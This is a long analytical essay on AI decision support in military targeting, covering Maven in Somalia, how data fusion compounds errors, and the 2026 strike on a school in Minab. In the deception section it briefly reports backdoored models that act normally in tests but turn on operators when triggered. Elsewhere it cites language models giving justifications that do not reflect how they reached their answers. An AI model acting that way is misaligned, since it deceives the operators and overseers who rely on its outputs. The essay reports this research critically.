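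The best test would be whether attacks became more accurate once forces had the technology. The closest thing to a public test is an analysis of Somalia that Airwars, which records civilian harm, published with The Intercept in November 2026. According to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), which draws on Manson's reporting, Maven reached Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia with US special forces, in December 2017. Its models had trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars such as those in Iraq and Afghanistan.

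The analysis compares the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after. These figures come from Bot Mutiny, with deaths per strike calculated from the first two rows.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

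Minimum civilian deaths roughly tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 reflect the higher number of deaths per strike. The increase in the share of strikes that harmed civilians also rests on few cases. About nine of the 64 earlier strikes, or one in seven, harmed civilians, and four more would have raised that share to about one in five.

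It is hard to say whether the earlier records missed four such strikes. According to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information from before 2019. Airwars later added thousands of sources, mostly Somali media and social media, which should have filled some gaps but may have done so unevenly. The totals also depend on which strikes are counted. The low end of Airwars' archived estimate for the whole campaign since 2007 is 91 deaths, fewer than the table's combined total of 104 for the two periods. This is probably because the archive counts only declared or likely US actions, while the new analysis includes alleged ones.

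The larger difficulty is that the rules changed at almost the same time. In March 2017 the Trump administration designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities. According to The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia*, US forces could previously target mostly only those members of the armed group al-Shabab whom they judged a threat to the United States, but after the designation they could kill anyone they deemed a member. Commanders no longer needed near certainty that civilians would be unharmed, lower-ranking officers could approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. Amnesty International counted 34 strikes in 2017 after the designation, more than in the previous five years combined. The surge therefore began about eight months before Maven arrived.

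Any of these changes could have raised the number of deaths without AI. They could also have combined with AI to do so, since looser rules permit more attacks and a detector finds more potential targets. The Intercept's article acknowledges the other causes and says that establishing AI's role across enough cases is "nigh impossible". It claims more firmly that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm, and the figures provide none. However, the detectors may still have prevented some deaths that the looser rules would otherwise have caused.

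To separate these effects, researchers would need to compare strikes that used Maven with strikes under the same rules that did not. The Pentagon rarely says which strikes used AI, and the number that Maven aided in Iraq and Syria remains classified.

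## How errors arise when data are combined

An aggregation error is an error caused or hidden by the way a system combines data. Such an error can put a bakery on a target list even when every sensor, database and model in the system works as designed.

More familiar mistakes have other causes. Haze or a faulty lens can make a sensor produce a false image. Source data can be wrong or too imprecise before they reach the system. Holland Michel notes in the ICRC study that early in the Iraq war, the GPS coordinates US forces often used to locate targets were accurate only to within 100 metres. People can also misread what a sensor shows them. He cites a December 2008 airstrike in Gaza that decision makers approved after mistaking the oxygen tanks some civilians were carrying for rockets.

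Suppose software receives a coordinate with a stated margin of error of 100 metres and attaches it to the nearest building on an accurate map. Both inputs are sound, but the building may be the wrong one, and the icon on the screen does not show the margin of error. A sharper camera would not prevent this mistake, which arises when the software matches the coordinate to a building.

The boundary between operator error and design error is not always clear. According to the same study, confusing displays contributed to the 1988 shooting down of an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655. One could blame the people who misread the screen or the designers who decided what it would show.

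### Rare targets

Suppose a district has 10,000 sites, of which 200 are military. A detector finds 90 per cent of the military sites and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. It therefore flags 180 military sites and 490 others, so only 27 per cent of the sites it flags are military. (The inputs to this and every calculation below are invented.)

The detector is working properly. It classifies almost 95 per cent of all sites correctly, though a program that never flagged anything would score 98 per cent, because only 2 per cent of sites are military. It flags 90 per cent of military sites and 5 per cent of harmless ones, but harmless sites are so much more common that most of the flags are false. The error arises when software turns the flags into a target list without allowing for how rare military sites are.

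Bayes' rule gives the same answer and makes it easier to add further evidence. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (2022), a report on statistics in investigations of suspected medical misconduct, states the rule in its odds form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds that a site is military, before the detector examines it, are 200 to 9,800, or 1 to 49. The likelihood ratio is the rate at which the detector flags military sites divided by the rate at which it flags other sites, here 90 per cent divided by 5 per cent, or 18. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives posterior odds of 18 to 49, so the probability that a flagged site is military is 27 per cent. In the medical report's starker example, a positive test has a likelihood ratio of 90, but the disease is so rare that a person who tests positive is still over 11 times more likely to be well than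 ill.

Where targets are rarer, a smaller share of the same detector's flags are right. If 50 of the 10,000 sites were military, about 8 per cent of its flags would be right. In the original district, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5 per cent to about 0.2 per cent for nine flags in ten to be right. Engineers can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold for a flag, but *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) notes that a very high threshold also drives the total number of flags towards zero. It is also harder to train a detector to recognise rare targets. Probasco and colleagues point out that developers have few training examples of an enemy's most valuable equipment, because it is often scarce and the enemy hides it.

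Other fields have long struggled with this arithmetic. Stefan Axelsson warned in 2000 that intrusion-detection programs for computers would bury real attacks in false alarms. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that researchers were still unclear about how low the false-alarm rate needed to be. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) observes that major studies of tools for assessing defendants before trial rarely report what share of flags are correct at the threshold in use. The published accuracy figures for Maven also omit this share.

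A detector can still be useful for deciding where to look even if only 27 per cent of its flags are correct. It cuts the search from 10,000 sites to 670, and analysts who examine each of those properly can discard most of the 490 false ones. It becomes dangerous when people treat flagged sites as confirmed without checking them.

### Sources that depend on one another

One remedy is to add a second source. If it has the same rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently, a second flag multiplies the odds that a site is military by 18 again, to 324 to 49. About 87 per cent of the sites that both sources flag are then military.

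But the second source may repeat the first, perhaps because it is a written report based on the same photograph. It then adds no evidence, so the share stays at 27 per cent. Software that assumes the sources are independent still calculates 87 per cent, because it receives two flags in either case. A third copy would raise the software's figure above 99 per cent.

| How the second source behaves | Military sites with two flags | Other sites with two flags | Share of double flags that are right |
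|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the first | 162 | about 25 | 87% |
| Copies the first half the time, otherwise independent | 171 | about 257 | 40% |
| Always copies the first | 180 | 490 | 27% |

The middle row is perhaps the most worrying, since partial copying is hard to notice and removes most of the benefit.

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists several ways data streams can come to depend on one another. They may share noise or rely on the same map, or one may already contain measurements from the other. In a headquarters, reports from two agencies might draw on one informant, or a database might hold both a report and its summary. Probasco and colleagues add that a platform may flood the data stream with readings from a single sensor, leading both people and computers to give that sensor too much weight.

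Even different types of data can share a cause. The ICRC study describes SKYNET, a US analysis system that used a well-known journalist's location and phone use to rate him as more likely to belong to al-Qaeda than many actual members. A journalist who reports on militants would both visit the places where they live and call them, so the two types of data are not independent evidence that he is a militant. The same problem could affect any system that combines a person's habits into a score, as an Israeli system reportedly did in Gaza.

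Dependence can also build up as units exchange estimates. *State Estimation* (2026) describes circular reasoning in which two connected robots take turns sending each other their estimates, and each treats what it receives as new evidence. Two headquarters could do the same with a single report that gives a launcher's position to within about 100 metres. If each starts with a copy and they combine the estimates by the usual formula for independent sources, the calculated margin of error shrinks to about 8 metres after ten messages, although nobody has looked at the launcher again.

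Engineers have a method for cases in which they do not know how far two estimates depend on each other. It works with variance, the square of the typical error. The usual formula for independent estimates adds their precision, which is one divided by the variance, so two estimates with a variance of 1 give a combined variance of 0.5. Covariance intersection takes a weighted average of the precisions instead:

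1/P = ω/P₁ + (1 − ω)/P₂

Here P₁ and P₂ are the variances of the two estimates, P is the variance of the result, and ω is a weight between 0 and 1. If both estimates have a variance of 1, so does the result, whatever the weight. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) explains that the method leaves out any gain in precision that might come from counting the same error twice.

If the sources really are independent, this cautious method throws away a real improvement. A designer can treat labels in a similar way by raising each source's likelihood ratio to a fractional power, with the powers adding up to one. Two flags in the invented district would then always give 27 per cent, even when the sources were independent and the correct figure was 87 per cent. Few staffs would accept a system in which a second flag from an equally good source never raised the probability.

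It is therefore better to find out how the sources are related. Ajgl and Straka (2024), in *Dual Approach to Inverse Covariance Intersection Fusion*, describe linear fusion methods as mature for cases where nothing is known about the dependence between sources, but still under active research for cases where it is partly known. Military staffs usually have partial knowledge. For example, they may suspect that two reports from the same district share an informant but be unable to measure how much the reports overlap.

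### Old records and unconnected databases

Even a low rate of change makes many old records wrong. Suppose that 1 per cent of sites change use each year and that every record was right when an analyst entered it. After seven years, the expected share of records that are still right is 0.99 to the seventh power, or 93.2 per cent, so about 68 records in 1,000 are wrong. (This ignores the few sites that change back.) At 3 per cent a year, about 190 would be wrong. Rented warehouses change use much more often than airfields, so the share of wrong records also varies by type of site.

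Combining an old record with new data can make it harder to tell how old the record's information is. For example, a database entry may contain a seven-year-old judgment about a building's use. If software matches this morning's satellite image of the building to that entry and updates the entry's only date, the judgment will look new, though the image may show only that the building still stands.

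Sometimes the correct information exists but is missing from the system in use. In 2015 US forces attacked a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. According to the ICRC study, operators had failed to load a no-strike list into the attack aircraft's guidance system, which contributed to the hospital being misidentified as a Taliban compound. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports a similar gap at Minab in Iran, where an analyst's note about a site that had become a school was stored in a tool that was not linked to the target database.

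An empty space on a map can therefore mean that analysts found nothing protected there, or that nobody connected the list of protected places. A display that does not show which databases it searched looks the same in both cases. Connecting more databases helps, but it also adds sources that may be copies of one another.

### Mistaken matches

A fusion system has to identify which data concern the same thing. *Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, describes a method called object-based production, in which the system creates an entry for each person, place or thing and stores everything known about it there. An analyst can then read one entry instead of searching a dozen archives, and might discover that a quiet farmhouse has received fuel deliveries every night.

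If two people or objects are merged into one entry, every later inference draws on data about both. A man who shares a name with a militia officer might have the officer's phone calls added to his entry, even though each call was recorded accurately. Linking calls to a person also assumes that nobody else uses the phone, as Holland Michel points out. The opposite error splits one person or object into two entries. A single missile launcher may then appear as two, or evidence that a building is not a valid target may be in an entry that nobody opens.

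The chance of a mismatch may depend little on the quality of the sensors. In the case of the suspected missile launcher, the software matched a radar detection to a drone detection because the distance between them was plausible for a single truck. If 20 similar trucks could have made the same drive and nothing else distinguished them, the chance that both sensors saw the same truck would be one in 20, even if both sensors were flawless. Mismatches are much more likely on a busy road than in an empty desert, where there may be only one candidate.

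### Lost uncertainty

Suppose a label is right only if five steps are right: the detection, the joining of two sightings, the database match, the judgment that the object is hostile, and the assumption that it has not moved. If each step is right nine times in ten and the errors are independent, the label is right 59 per cent of the time, but a screen that shows only one step's score will show 90 per cent.

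Designers cannot always solve this by showing a better number. Uncertainty about a truck's position is measured in metres and uncertainty about its speed in kilometres an hour, while uncertainty about whether an unseen object exists may have no good measure at all. Holland Michel adds that total uncertainty grows when these uncertainties interact, and that a single indicator conveys it poorly. Combining two sources that look exact can therefore produce a picture that is less certain than either of them, depending on what question the commander is asking.

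A score can also be wrong from the beginning. A system is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so that about 90 of every 100 labels with a score of 90 per cent are correct. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a Defense One report from 2021, describes an experimental program that was poorly calibrated. The program first received data from a sensor looking for a single missile from an oblique angle, then from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above. It was right about 25 per cent of the time, but its confidence was 90 per cent. Major General Daniel Simpson blamed the training data.

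This was an old experimental program, and its results are weak evidence about current models. But it shows how an inaccurate confidence score can cause errors in later steps of a fusion system. A confidence of 90 per cent means odds of 9 to 1 in favour, while a success rate of 25 per cent means odds of 3 to 1 against, so the next step receives odds that are 27 times too high.

Wording can also hide uncertainty. Probasco and colleagues compare a system message that gives a 90 per cent chance of an uprising with one reporting that unrest followed in 90 per cent of past cases with certain indicators. With the second, an officer can ask how many cases there were and whether this one resembles them. Pfaff also worries that staff may treat a probability as a certainty.

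### Deception

An enemy can deliberately make sources agree. A dummy tank with a heater and a radio transmitter may look like a real tank to a camera, an infrared sensor and a listening post, even though these work on different principles and have no fault in common.

In the earlier example of a district with 200 military sites and two independent sources, the enemy might add 200 decoys that each source flags as often as it flags real sites. Both sources would then flag 162 real sites, 162 decoys and about 25 others, so 46 per cent of the places flagged by both would be real sites. The software would still calculate 87 per cent because its calculation does not account for the decoys.

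A decoy in an empty field mostly wastes the attacker's missile. Civilians are in more danger if the decoy stands in a village, or if enemy forces disguise military vehicles as civilian ones and make every ordinary truck look suspicious. Camouflage also limits where automatic recognition works. A Ukrainian weapon maker told Air Force Times that autonomous targeting is effective in massive offensives "where targets are not camouflaged". He was talking about weapons, but decision support can use the same recognition software.

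An enemy can also tamper with the data. Holland Michel mentions fake radio signals and fake online media, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that an enemy might corrupt a model's training data. They also describe models that behave normally in tests but work against their operators when a particular trigger appears. Researchers have observed such failures in experiments, which is weaker evidence than finding one in a fielded military system. Combining data from different sensors can sometimes expose a deception. For example, a decoy tank without a heater may look real to a camera but cold to a thermal sensor. This helps only if the system shows the disagreement instead of averaging it out.

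### Invented content in summaries

A language model can hallucinate a connection between two true statements. Suppose one report places a convoy near a bridge and another places an enemy engineer unit in the same town. A summary might state that the engineers are preparing the bridge for the convoy, though neither report supports this. A busy commander is most likely to remember this part of the summary.

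The model's stated reasons may also be false. Probasco and colleagues cite research in which language models gave justifications that matched users' expectations but did not reflect how the models had reached their answers. In other research, explanations like these made people more willing to accept wrong recommendations. Asking a model to explain a wrong answer may therefore make users more likely to accept it.

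Pfaff writes that Donovan, a planning assistant from the company Scale AI, lacked tools for calculation and geography, so it would guess at movement rates if a planner asked about them. He thinks a guess need not be worse than a calculation if the model and data are good enough, and he may be right about some judgments. But a planner who needs to know how long a column will take to cover 40 kilometres of mountain road would do better to use software that calculates it.

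In the Air Force's DASH-2 exercise, AI tools produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three. Not all of the AI plans would have worked, according to a Breaking Defense report (2025) reproduced in ThreatBeat's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*. Unworkable plans are tolerable if someone checks for them, and the extra options may include one the staff had missed. But the eight seconds do not include the time needed for checking.

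An invented claim can also become a source for later summaries. If an officer files the summary about the bridge as a report, the next day's summary may draw on it, and the claim will then appear to be supported by two days of reporting.

### Why testing each component can miss these errors

Separate tests of the detector and the database are necessary, but a system can pass all of them and still combine the results badly.

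Tests can overstate how often a detector's flags are right, because test sets often contain a much higher proportion of targets than real districts do. In the invented district, 27 per cent of the detector's flags are right. With the same error rates, about 95 per cent would be right in a test where half the pictures showed military sites. Low error rates are also hard to measure. A detector that wrongly flags 0.2 per cent of civilian sites would be expected to make only two such mistakes in a test with 1,000 civilian sites, too few for a reliable estimate.

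Other errors arise only when components are combined. A test of one source cannot reveal that another source copies it. A tracker that performs well with clean detections may perform poorly with the detector's real output, and its mistakes then pass to the classifier. The ICRC warns that machine learning systems can produce such cascading errors in ways that testers cannot anticipate. An audit on the day analysts load a database also cannot find records that become outdated later.

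A better test would follow the whole process. Testers could prepare a district where they know the truth about every site, plant copied reports, old records and decoys in the data, and count how many of the final recommendations are right. The district would need many ordinary sites and very few military ones. Such a test is expensive, and it would be out of date once the enemy changed tactics or the supplier changed the model. CSET therefore recommends that units certify regularly and share performance data with specialists. Current practice probably falls short of this. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, question whether the Pentagon can evaluate systems before it deploys them.

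### What calibration, source tracing and expiry dates can repair

Engineers can make scores less misleading by calibrating them, which means comparing a system's past scores with the truth and adjusting them. In the invented district, a calibrated detector would show 27 per cent beside each flag, a much better warning than 90 per cent, but it still would not show which of the 670 flags were wrong. If a unit took the detector to the district with only 50 military sites, the screen would still show 27 per cent when the true figure was 8. Calibrating each source separately does not correct for dependence between sources, because two calibrated scores of 27 per cent can still combine into a false 87. Engineers could calibrate the final output instead, but that takes a large number of cases in which someone later learned the truth, and in war that may happen only for targets that were struck.

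Source tracing addresses dependence between reports more directly. If each record carries its provenance, software can detect that two reports came from one photograph and count them once. Provenance also helps officers catch invented claims in summaries. Tracing works less well when an agency has removed details of a source to protect it. It also cannot show that two analysts shared a mistaken assumption, or that a target is a decoy, because images of a decoy are themselves authentic.

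An expiry date can stop a system from proposing a target if nobody has confirmed what the site is used for within a set period. The right period depends on how often sites change use and how many analysts are available. If 1 per cent of 1,000 sites change use each year and analysts check each record once every seven years, spreading the work evenly, they make about 143 checks a year and about 34 records are wrong at any time. Annual checks would cut the number of wrong records to about five but would require 1,000 checks a year. The checks must also use evidence that could show a change, because another picture of the same roof may not reveal one, and the wrong record would then be renewed for another year.

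The rule for expired entries should also differ for targets and protected places. The safe response to an expired entry is to take a barracks off the target list until someone has checked it, but to keep a hospital protected. A single rule that deleted every expired entry would leave the hospital unmarked.

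## The strike on the school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. Classes were in session, and more than 150 people died, most of them children. The school stood on land that had once been part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force. According to American officials, the US target database still listed it as a Guard facility.

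Outsiders can examine physical evidence such as satellite images and video of a missile. Most of what is known about events inside the American headquarters comes from officials who spoke anonymously about an unreleased Pentagon inquiry. Bloomberg obtained the fullest account in September, and the Los Angeles Times also ran it as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*.

### The attack and the dead

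On 17 September, the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, a panel of experts created by the UN Human Rights Council, published its findings on the strike. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026) quotes them at length. The mission placed the attack between 10.30 and 11.30 and counted seven points of detonation across the school and the neighbouring naval base. Two missiles hit the school a short time apart, the first on the lower floor and the second on the upper floor, where children had moved.

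Weapons specialists identified the missile as a Tomahawk cruise missile, which the US Navy fires from ships and submarines. An Israeli military spokesperson told Human Rights Watch (2026) that the military was not aware of any Israeli strikes in the area. The mission also concluded that the school building was "the intended point of impact". If that is right, the missiles hit the building that planners had targeted, and the mistake was about what the building was.

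Counts of the dead differ. The UN mission gives at least 156. Drop Site News, whose reporters interviewed teachers, parents and firefighters, also counts at least 156, including 120 children and 26 teachers, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). Bloomberg reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media put the total at 168, most of them children, according to Mint's *UN experts flag two US strikes in Iran over possible war crimes*. But Iranian officials in Geneva told Reuters (2026) in March that all 168 were children. An early report, Middle East Eye's *UN investigates strike on Iranian girls' school*, gave at least 175.

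The later death counts cluster around 156, which is probably the best figure available. They may not be fully independent, because The Business Times' *UN mission cites possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports more than 150 dead, about 120 of them schoolchildren, and attributes those figures to Iranian officials.

### A school on an old naval site

Commercial satellite images show new walls and entrances separating the school from the base, apparently complete by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch, and ground markings for assembly rows and games. *Amnesty’s research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) describes an image from 1 December 2025 in which people are visible in front of the school and the paint looks fresher than in September 2024. The base had also changed, with extended walls, new gates and two probable guard positions. American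 officials told Bloomberg that the school operated openly.

Once walls separated the school from the base, the records needed to list them as two sites. A label of "naval facility" would have been wrong for the school, though still correct for the base. Nobody has published the database entry, so it is unclear whether the school had its own entry or shared one with the base.

At least one American intelligence analyst noticed the changes. Officials say the analyst logged remarks about them in 2019, in the system that had no link to the main target database. According to The Decoder, staff reviewed the building several times but nobody updated its entry.

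The Decoder also relays a New York Times report that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the walls had been up for two years and the playground markings for at least one, so its age would not fully explain the mistake. An analyst who asked whether the building was a school could probably have found signs of one, if the picture was as sharp as the commercial image from 2018. Perhaps nobody asked. Someone who had just read that the site belonged to a navy might also have taken a pitch and straight lines on the ground for part of a barracks.

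### The target database and its delayed replacement

The main US database for developing targets, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), dates from the 1980s. It still relies heavily on manual data entry, so a site's entry can stay the same for years after a school opens there. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. The Decoder reports that in Syria in the mid-2010s, some American target data were 10 or 20 years old.

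The Defense Intelligence Agency, which oversees MIDB, is supposed to replace it with a more automated system, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS). MARS is years behind schedule, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. When Bloomberg asked about the flaws and the delay, the agency did not address them directly and referred to the thorough work of its analysts.

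MARS might not have saved the school. It would have needed a connection to the tool that held the 2019 note, and a person or program would have had to treat the analyst's remarks as a reason to reopen the entry. Some targeting experts hope for a simpler automated check that compares target records with public services such as Google Maps and sends any mismatch to a person. This seems promising for a school whose existence was public.

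Target vetting was another opportunity to catch the mistake, but American doctrine makes it optional. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting for strikes on the first day of a new campaign. Central Command, which carried out the attack, reviewed its targets beforehand, but it remains unclear whether it requested vetting. Vetting might have stopped the strike if the agencies had found the 2019 note, but if they had consulted only MIDB, they would have confirmed the mistaken information.

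Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led Project Maven, said there was no excuse for a command failing to verify its intelligence. He said targeting had withered as a career field during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs.

### From the database to the launch

The account of what happened inside Central Command comes almost entirely from the unnamed officials. They told Bloomberg that in the last days of February the Trump administration demanded an assault overwhelming enough to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. The order left little time to finalise targets, and the campaign hit more than 1,000 of them in its first 24 hours. The New Indian Express, which summarises Bloomberg's reporting, adds that the collapse of negotiations shortly before the war had left even less time for this work.

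The Revolutionary Guard's navy was high on Central Command's list because it defends the Persian Gulf and the Strait of Hormuz and sometimes disrupts shipping there. Staff entered the Minab site, still classified as a Guard facility, into Maven along with other potential targets. It was among the targets recommended for the first day. The published accounts do not say whether the software gave it that ranking or whether people did so using the software.

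In earlier conflicts, staff had taken hours to prepare a list of proposed targets, including judging how each one served the operation's objectives. The officials said Maven condensed much of this work into several minutes. The site then went through the later stages of review. According to The New Indian Express, confidence in its military classification stayed high throughout. The reviewers' agreement is weak evidence that the classification was correct if they all took it from the same entry.

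The officials said some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven's AI and expected it to flag old information or inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. It is unclear why they expected this. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts said that the government is primarily responsible for data quality, and that users of such tools often form their own understanding of what the software does, which may differ from the contract. A record's age may go unchecked if staff believe the software checks it and the supplier believes staff do.

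Pentagon teams responsible for reducing civilian harm might also have examined the site. The Biden administration built up these teams after an American drone strike in Kabul killed 10 civilians in August 2021. People with direct knowledge told Bloomberg that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later cut the teams by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team fell from 10 to 1.

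Nobody from that team reviewed the Minab site. The officials blamed the cuts and a decision to leave the team out of planning and operations. Such reviews were never mandatory, but they had become routine. Reviewers map the civilian surroundings, assess whether civilians are present and look for less dangerous ways to strike.

It is unclear whether a review would have raised doubts about the site. Mapping the civilian surroundings seems the check most likely to have found a school, because it does not have to start from the target entry. However, even the original team of ten would have had about 100 targets each if it had tried to examine them all. Lawfare argued early in the inquiry that investigators should consider whether dismantling the teams helped make the attack possible.

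### A database failure, or too much reliance on Maven

No public account shows that AI chose the school unaided. The Decoder repeats earlier reports that Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but it does not connect Claude to the targeting of the school. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that humans keep the final authority over what to attack and when. The dispute is therefore about how much the software contributed to a decision that people approved.

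A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was not responsible for the quality of the data or for detecting flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. A person familiar with the matter said that after the strike Palantir added checks to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for reasons to disqualify the target, and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. The person said the checks had already caught some anomalies.

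There is a strong case that this was mainly a database failure. The classification had been out of date for years, and human reviewers had repeatedly left it unchanged. The old target data in Syria predate Project Maven, so American forces could accumulate stale records without AI. A staff working from printouts would have started with the same wrong entry for Minab and might well have approved the same strike. Palantir can also fairly say that a program that accurately displays a wrong record has not malfunctioned.

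But the wrong entry explains only how the school came to be a proposed target. The proposal still had to pass every later stage before anyone fired, and reliance on Maven may have mattered there. When preparing a list took hours, staff had more opportunity to open a folder and question a football pitch. Those who expected Maven to flag old data could take the lack of a warning to mean that the data were current. Palantir's later changes suggest that software can check for this kind of problem, and that Maven lacked at least some of those checks in February.

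The evidence for this second account is weaker. It comes from unnamed officials, who said that some staff relied too much on Maven but did not say publicly how many, or whether any of them handled the Minab site. People inside a command may prefer to blame software or staff cuts, while Palantir has an interest in blaming the data. Figures on how often staff caught stale records before and after they had Maven would help, but none are public.

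The strike probably would not have happened without the database error, and reliance on Maven was plausibly one reason nobody corrected the error in time. A slower review might have kept the school off the target list, but a correct entry almost certainly would have. Repairing the database would still not be enough, because even a well-run database will contain some outdated entries, and a force that attacks 1,000 targets in a day needs some way to find those entries before it fires.

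### The UN finding and the American response

The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. According to The Business Times, the mission concluded that the failure to update the databases and confirm that the building was a military objective went beyond negligence, and that the United States had acted "recklessly" while aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object. It described the school as clearly identifiable and found no evidence of military use.

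National or international courts could use these findings, which are not themselves a court judgment. The mission interviewed 73 people for its whole report, which also covers Iran's violent suppression of protests. It also used satellite images, video, photographs and munitions analysis. This evidence is good for establishing what the building looked like and what hit it, but it is less direct evidence of what American planners knew. Published descriptions of the mission's sources do not mention internal US military records. Amnesty International used more than 30 satellite images and 28 videos in its own inquiry, but interviewed only three people with knowledge of the attack or the area, all of them outside Iran.

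The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that American forces had hit the school, the officials told Bloomberg, and by early March a preliminary internal review had found that the US was probably responsible. President Trump nevertheless suggested at one point that Iran had done it. In June he said nobody had attacked the school on purpose and, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*, told reporters, "Mistakes are made. War is nasty." On 14 July he told Fox News he doubted anyone would ever be able to say what had happened.

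After the UN report, a White House spokeswoman said the Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. The Pentagon declined to comment on the report and said its own investigation was continuing.

Hegseth had announced that investigation on 13 March. Just Security describes it as a command investigation, an administrative inquiry by an officer Central Command appointed. In July, CNN reported that the Pentagon had delayed an intelligence review connected to the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In September, officials told Bloomberg that the main investigation had been all but complete for several months. Both accounts could be true if the intelligence review was separate from the main investigation, but the public record does not establish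 whether it was.

Cooper promised Congress transparency in May, and lawmakers demanded the findings in July. In October, Hegseth's advisers told some Pentagon staff that they intended to hold the report at least until after the midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand called the delay "disgraceful", and more than 70 Democratic lawmakers wrote to Hegseth about civilian casualties in Iran. Draft defence bills in both chambers included provisions to force disclosure. The elections took place on 3 November, and as of 4 December there was no known release of the report.

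## Information overload and the time left for checking

Information overload occurs when more information arrives than a person or staff can assess in the time available, so their decisions get worse. Linking the target database to the tool that held the 2019 note about the Minab school would have given everyone who reviewed the site access to the note. But it would also have brought in every other note in that tool, and someone would still have had to notice the right one in time.

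Overload is easy to confuse with uncertainty, stress and distraction, which need different remedies. Uncertainty comes from missing or ambiguous information, and more data may reduce it while making overload worse. Stress is a reaction to danger or pressure, and a sailor watching one blip that may be a missile can be under great stress with almost nothing to read. A distraction, such as a phone call, takes attention away from a task the person could otherwise manage. An overloaded officer with 400 reports to read in an hour has nine seconds for each, and may miss the one that matters even if the reports are accurate and the officer is calm and undisturbed.

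Staffs without AI already leave out information when they have too much to process, and they often choose badly what to omit. War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, describes staff officers who run short of time and make arbitrary choices about which data to include, exclude or simplify. Since nobody reads everything, a fair assessment of filtering software has to compare it with these officers.

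### Whether filtering lightens the load

Military leaders present AI as a solution to information overload. Admiral Cooper said in March that it helps leaders "cut through the noise", according to Newswav's *Congress calls for oversight following reports US military is using AI*. Stanley (2026) testified to the House Armed Services Committee that Maven's engineers worked alongside its users and built the software around how people decide "under the pressure of endless data". *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* illustrates the hoped-for result with a scene in which a Ukrainian commander receives only the information he needs for one strike, while analysts at headquarters work through the rest.

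Some of this relief is real. Stanley has also said that staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems (Lyngaas, 2026, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*).

Critics reply that AI shifts the workload from reading feeds to checking recommendations. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* warns of recommendations that arrive faster than people can question them. War on the Rocks points out that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saved.

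Suppose a staff has 1,000 reports and each takes a minute to read. Reading them all would take almost 17 hours. Software turns them into 50 recommendations, each based on 20 different reports. An officer who checks every recommendation against all its sources still has to read all 1,000 reports and saves no time. Checking only the three most important sources for each recommendation would take two and a half hours, but the software has probably chosen which three are most important.

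Whether AI filtering reduces a staff's workload depends on whether its recommendations are much easier to check than to find. An analyst may need to search hours of video to find a tank, but only a second to confirm it in a clear image. A claim that a building is still a barracks can take as long to check as it took to establish, because the officer needs recent evidence about who uses the building. Filtering saves staff a great deal of work in the first case, but in the second it may only postpone the work until there is less time to do it.

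### Experiments on volume and attention

Marusich (2016) tested the effect of information volume in two experiments with a simulated command task. The first varied how much information each participant received and measured the speed and accuracy of their decisions. The second varied the amount of information and its reliability. Extra information did not improve performance in either experiment, even though it was relevant to the task. These results suggest that giving a commander more relevant data does not necessarily lead to better decisions.

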